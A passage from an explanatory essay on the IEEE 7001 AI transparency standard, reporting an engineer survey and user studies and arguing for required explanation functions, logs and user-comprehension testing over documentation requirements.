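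Schor and colleagues asked people who build such systems what they thought of the standard. In a survey of 40 people, 30 of the 36 who answered the question agreed that transparency for users was important, but only 10 of the 40 said they were likely to explain a system's most recent activity. The researchers then showed 22 of them one of the first three user levels, applied to either video moderation or credit scoring. Four found the level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven found it inappropriate. More than half thought the levels gave too little information to act on. One engineer with 30 years' experience couldn't tell whether a system had met level 1, because the standard didn't specify who the users were or what they needed to know.

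The group was small and recruited through professional and personal networks, and the interviews took place before IEEE published the final standard. Eighteen of the 22 used no standards for the parts of a system that users see, so unfamiliarity may explain some of their reaction. Winfield and colleagues also intended IEEE 7001 as a general framework, to be followed by more precise versions for fields such as healthcare. But the engineer's complaint is still serious, because the standard's levels are supposed to be testable.

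Too much information can also hide what matters, a problem Schor and colleagues cite as the "transparency paradox". In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), participants wanted quick answers suited to their situation, with the option to explore further, rather than long documents. They were designing information about security and privacy, but people using AI agents probably want the same.

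These are good objections to requiring documents, but they are weaker against requiring functions, such as a button that reports why the robot stayed on its dock and the log behind it, because those aren't paperwork. Without a fixed requirement, a company can remove information whenever it likes, as Claude Code's users found when the file names disappeared. A rule that users must be able to find out which records an agent relied on would have prevented that without specifying the screen layout.

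Regulators could also test understanding directly by letting people like the robot's intended users try it, staging skipped rounds with different causes, and counting how many people correctly decide whether to take the tablet. The Bath researchers' questionnaires about R5 show that a small team can run a simple test of this kind. Such a test would cost more than checking a manual, and makers might prepare their robots for the staged situations and neglect others, but they could not pass it just by adding pages to the instructions.
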